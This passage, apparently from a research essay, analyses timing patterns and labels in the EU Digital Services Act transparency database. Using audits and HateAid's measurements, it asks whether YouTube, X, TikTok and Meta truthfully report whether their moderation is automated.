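YouTube reported a median of about 112,800 actions a day over the period, but on 5 October 2023 it reported 732,400. Nearly all of them disabled ads that YouTube considered outside the scope of its service, and YouTube labeled them as not automated. Trujillo and colleagues thought this implausible but didn't have the data to investigate further. Three more spikes followed in mid-December, each above 1.25 million actions in a day. In most of those cases, YouTube reported that software had found the content and that the decision was not automated.

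Moderator counts help show whether people could have done this work. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) lists the number of moderators given in each platform's transparency report, a periodic summary that the Act also requires. YouTube reported 1,974 for the first half of 2023. If they had all spent 5 October on these ads, each would have handled about 371, which allows 78 seconds per ad in an eight-hour day. The December spikes would have allowed at most 46 seconds. That is fast but possible, so the volume alone does not disprove the label. But every moderator would have had to stop all other work, and the count may not include the people who review ads.

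A likelier explanation is that somebody made one decision, such as banning an advertiser or a type of product, and software applied it to hundreds of thousands of ads. YouTube could then call the decision manual with some justification, although no one had looked at most of the ads. A spike like this is good evidence that software carried out the restrictions, but weak evidence about who decided to impose them.

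YouTube labeled two later spikes differently. On 21 July 2024, it restricted a large number of ads for certain types of business. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) found that YouTube had labeled all of these decisions as automated. On 30 September 2024, YouTube restricted a large number of fraudulent ads. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube labeled these decisions as fully manual, unlike on the surrounding days. It is hard to tell from outside whether YouTube handled the two cases differently or described similar procedures in different words.

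### Labels that contradict the platforms' own reports

In its statements from the first 100 days, X reported that it used no automated detection, made no automated decisions, and acted on every item the day the content appeared. For that to be true, someone would have had to notice every offending post, and a moderator would have had to act on it, before midnight on the day it was posted.

X's own transparency report contradicts this. For 28 August to 20 October 2023, X declared 56,000 actions on content, 36.5% of them automated, and 2 million on accounts, 74.3% of them automated. It also declared over four times as many actions in those 54 days as the 466,400 statements it filed in 100 days. The transparency report shows that the automation label was wrong. The implausible dates were a good reason to distrust X's records, but they could have had a mundane cause, such as a form that copied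 the same day into both fields.

Other platforms also reported their use of automation inconsistently. Meta reported that, in the middle of 2023, software made about 94% of content removals on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. In the database, however, neither platform labeled any decision as fully automated, and nearly all were labeled "partially" automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen this label because people regularly check the accuracy of its systems, but they object that nobody is involved when the software acts on a particular post. TikTok, by contrast, reported less automation in its transparency report than in its database statements. According to the report, software made 45% of removals other than ads in September 2023, while according to the statements, the share was 95% for a partly overlapping period.

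These contradictions limit what anyone can learn by comparing timing with the labels. Papaevangelou and Votta compared them for 439 million statements and found that automated moderation was faster. In France, where TikTok relied more on manual detection, the median delay was over 30 days, and on YouTube delays sometimes exceeded 100 days. They left X out of this comparison because they considered its data unreliable.

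The difference is consistent with people being slow, but much of it may arise before anyone makes a decision. Software can scan a post as it goes up, while manual detection often can't begin until a user sees the post and reports it. Platforms may also send moderators the harder cases.

Some moderation delays seem to come from a schedule rather than a backlog. From March to October 2024, certain actions on Facebook consistently came about one month after the content appeared. Tessa and colleagues suggest that this delay reflects either batches of reviews or scheduled automated moderation. Both explanations involve a schedule, but software makes the decisions only in the second.

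At LinkedIn, by contrast, a delay accompanied signs of deliberate review. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn acted on a large number of comments that users had posted about 45 days earlier. It labeled almost all the decisions as manual and gave election-related misinformation as the reason, whereas platforms usually chose a vaguer category. The specific reason is better evidence of human review than the delay, because a program could also have worked through a backlog of old comments in one day.

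### Answers after exactly 30 minutes

The German organization HateAid, which supports people who face digital violence, measured how long platforms take to answer a report, a figure the database leaves out. For *Rights without reach*, published in December 2025, its staff sent 301 reports of illegal content to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025, after lawyers had checked each item. HateAid often complained when a platform refused to remove something, and it made 134 complaints in all.

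In 2024, TikTok answered 62% of the reports it processed, and 76% of the complaints, after exactly 30 minutes. Many of its other answers came at multiples of half an hour, such as 1 hour 30 minutes or 1 day 7 hours 30 minutes. In 2025, 36% of reports still followed the pattern. HateAid took this as a strong sign of automated processing and pointed out that TikTok had never told it about any automation, although Article 16(6) requires such disclosure.

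HateAid warns that its results are not representative, and its samples are small. If it had divided its reports evenly between the five platforms and the two years, TikTok would have received about 30 in 2024 and answered perhaps 24. Even if those 24 were a random sample, the true rate behind the 62% could be anywhere from about 43% to 81%, and the fall to 36% the next year might be partly chance. But the sample is large enough to show that a timer was involved. If 24 answers had come at random minutes within an hour, the probability that 15 of them took exactly 30 minutes would be far below one in a trillion.

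The regularity also reveals what kind of timer it was. A program that sent out answers on the hour and half hour would produce waits of anything up to 30 minutes, because reports arrive at all times. An exact wait of 30 minutes means that the clock started separately for each report. That is a fixed release delay, and it could hide a human decision. Take a report that arrives at 14:07:

| Who decides | Time of decision | Answer sent |
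|---|---|---|
| A program | 14:07 | 14:37 |
| A moderator who reads the post | 14:22 | 14:37 |
| A program, with a moderator approving the result unread | 14:31 | 14:37 |

HateAid would have measured 30 minutes in every case. The longer waits fit the same mechanism. If TikTok's system checked every half hour whether a decision was ready, a moderator who finished after 31 hours and 10 minutes would appear to have taken 31 hours and 30 minutes.

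TikTok's transparency report describes a process that may explain some of the quick answers. Software first checks each report of illegal content against TikTok's rules, and a moderator considers the law only if the software finds no violation. The software might therefore have settled the quick cases by removing the post. But removals can't account for all the quick answers, because TikTok removed only 26% of the content that HateAid reported in 2024. It left about a fifth of reports unanswered over the whole project, so removals would have made up roughly a third of the answers. Even if every removal took exactly 30 minutes, more than a quarter of the answers would have been refusals that also took exactly 30 minutes. By TikTok's description, a moderator should have looked at each of those refusals.

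The complaints raise a more serious question, because Article 20(6) requires human involvement in every complaint and the explanation about a first check covers only reports. A moderator could have decided each complaint within half an hour, so the 30-minute wait doesn't establish whether the decisions were automated. TikTok's internal records would show whether a moderator made them.

Better evidence of automation came from posts in "algospeak", in which people replace letters with emojis or unusual characters so that filters will miss the meaning. In 2024, TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of the clearly illegal posts of this kind that HateAid reported. Human readers could easily understand them, so the silence suggests that many never reached a moderator. (A moderator might also have seen some of them and never sent an answer.)

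X answered 30% of reports in under ten minutes and 9% in under five. In each of the two years, it answered one within a minute. X states in its transparency report that people review all reports and complaints, but HateAid could not see how they would manage this in a few minutes. In most of these cases, they plausibly could. A moderator can read and judge a short insult in less than a minute, and with enough staff there may be no queue. Other users might also have reported the same post earlier, so that a moderator was already looking at it. The answers within a minute are harder to explain this way, but there were only two.

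HateAid drew the opposite conclusion about Meta. Facebook answered only 14% of reports within an hour and Instagram 5%, which HateAid took as a sign that people assessed them. Meta also stated this in its transparency reports, but the slow responses add little support because automated decisions can wait in a queue too. Speed would be equally weak evidence of how Meta handles complaints. In 2024, half of the complaints to Facebook took more than seven days to settle, while in 2025 it settled 94% within three days and rejected nearly all. That could mean more automation, more staff, or moderators following the looser content rules that Meta adopted in January 2025.

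HateAid quotes no direct reply from TikTok or X to its findings on timing. The closest they come to a reply is the statements in their transparency reports. X could prove that it follows the process described in its statement only by releasing its records.

### Later audits

The audits of 2025 and 2026 found little improvement in the data. Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and compared the last 100 days with the first 100 days of the database. X still reported no delay and labeled 99% of its decisions as entirely manual. The small difference from its earlier records was not statistically significant. On average, platforms still gave the catch-all reason "scope of platform service" for about 41% of actions, down from 43%.

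TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn all filed statements with impossible dates, which showed them acting on content before it was published. TikTok filed more than 12,000 of these on 10 May 2024 alone. These errors made up only about 0.1% of its statements for the day, but a researcher looking for unusually fast decisions would find them first.

In July 2025, the European Commission introduced a standard format for transparency reports, which allowed automated comparison with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for the second half of 2025, when the same eight platforms filed 630.27 million statements. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and many of the older faults remained. Facebook and Instagram filed nothing for two days at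 the end of July and then caught up on 1 August, so filing dates would show a pause and a burst unrelated to moderation. LinkedIn still had a strong weekly cycle two years after the first audit.

The new reports also contained some surprising figures. YouTube declared 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Its parent company, Google, had stated in the same report that the number of users should not generally exceed the combined number of residents and businesses, about 26.5 million.

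A complete form can still omit important information. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. All of them included whether the decision was automated, as the form requires, but 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. Brandes also wrote a false decision record for an experiment, and it passed every automatic check because such checks can only compare a record with itself. A platform that labels all its decisions as manual would pass these checks too.

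European Commission officials met the largest platforms on 2 December 2026 to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports, according to *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The participants committed to publishing the most accurate data possible. Meta has also promised the Commission that it will make reporting and complaining easier on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Easier reporting would help groups such as HateAid collect larger samples, but it would not make the labels more reliable.

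Outside auditors also review the largest platforms every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and have built a tool to search them.

### What exact times would allow

Article 40 of the Act lets regulators and approved researchers request data from inside a platform. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these requests to check the database. Researchers would obtain the moderated content with its timestamps and internal flags, work out what each statement of reasons should have contained, and compare that with what the platform filed.

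The same access could provide a proper test of timing evidence. For a random sample of cases, researchers would need the exact times at which:

- the content went up
- a report or an automatic flag arrived
- a moderator opened the case, if anyone did
- the platform recorded its decision
- the restriction took effect and the answer went out

Researchers would use the time at which a moderator opened the case, instead of the platform's label, to determine whether a decision was automated. If nobody opened the case before the decision, the decision was automated, even if the platform labelled it otherwise in the statement of reasons. If somebody opened it for two seconds, the researchers could put it in a separate group for approvals too quick to involve much thought.

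They would then hide this information and try to work out who had decided each case from the times of the report and the answer, which are all an outsider could see. The first result would be an error rate for organizations' real decisions, which none of the Twitter or Moltbook studies could provide. Leaving out each platform in turn, as Hays and colleagues did with collections of Twitter accounts, would show whether the test also worked on companies not used to develop it.

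Researchers could also repeat the test with less precise times, first using hours and then dates alone. TikTok's 30-minute pattern would disappear at the first step. If the test still worked with dates alone, the public database would be more useful than it now appears. If it failed without minutes, the Commission would have a good reason to add a time to the form.

The base-rate problem would be reversed here, because most decisions are automated. TikTok labeled 92% of its early decisions as fully automated. If that is accurate, then out of every 1,000 decisions, a test with the error rates used earlier (85% of automated cases caught, 10% of human ones wrongly flagged) would classify 72 of the 80 human decisions as human, along with 138 of the 920 automated ones. About two thirds of the decisions that looked human would therefore be automated. The test would be far better at confirming automation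 than at finding the decisions a person had made.

Even with full access, researchers would have to rely on logs that the platform keeps. Brandes cites research on AI agents showing that records written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing. Moderation offers a partial way around this because platforms often outsource the work. A contractor's shift records would show how many people were on duty at a given hour, and researchers could compare that number with the decisions the platform says its moderators made.
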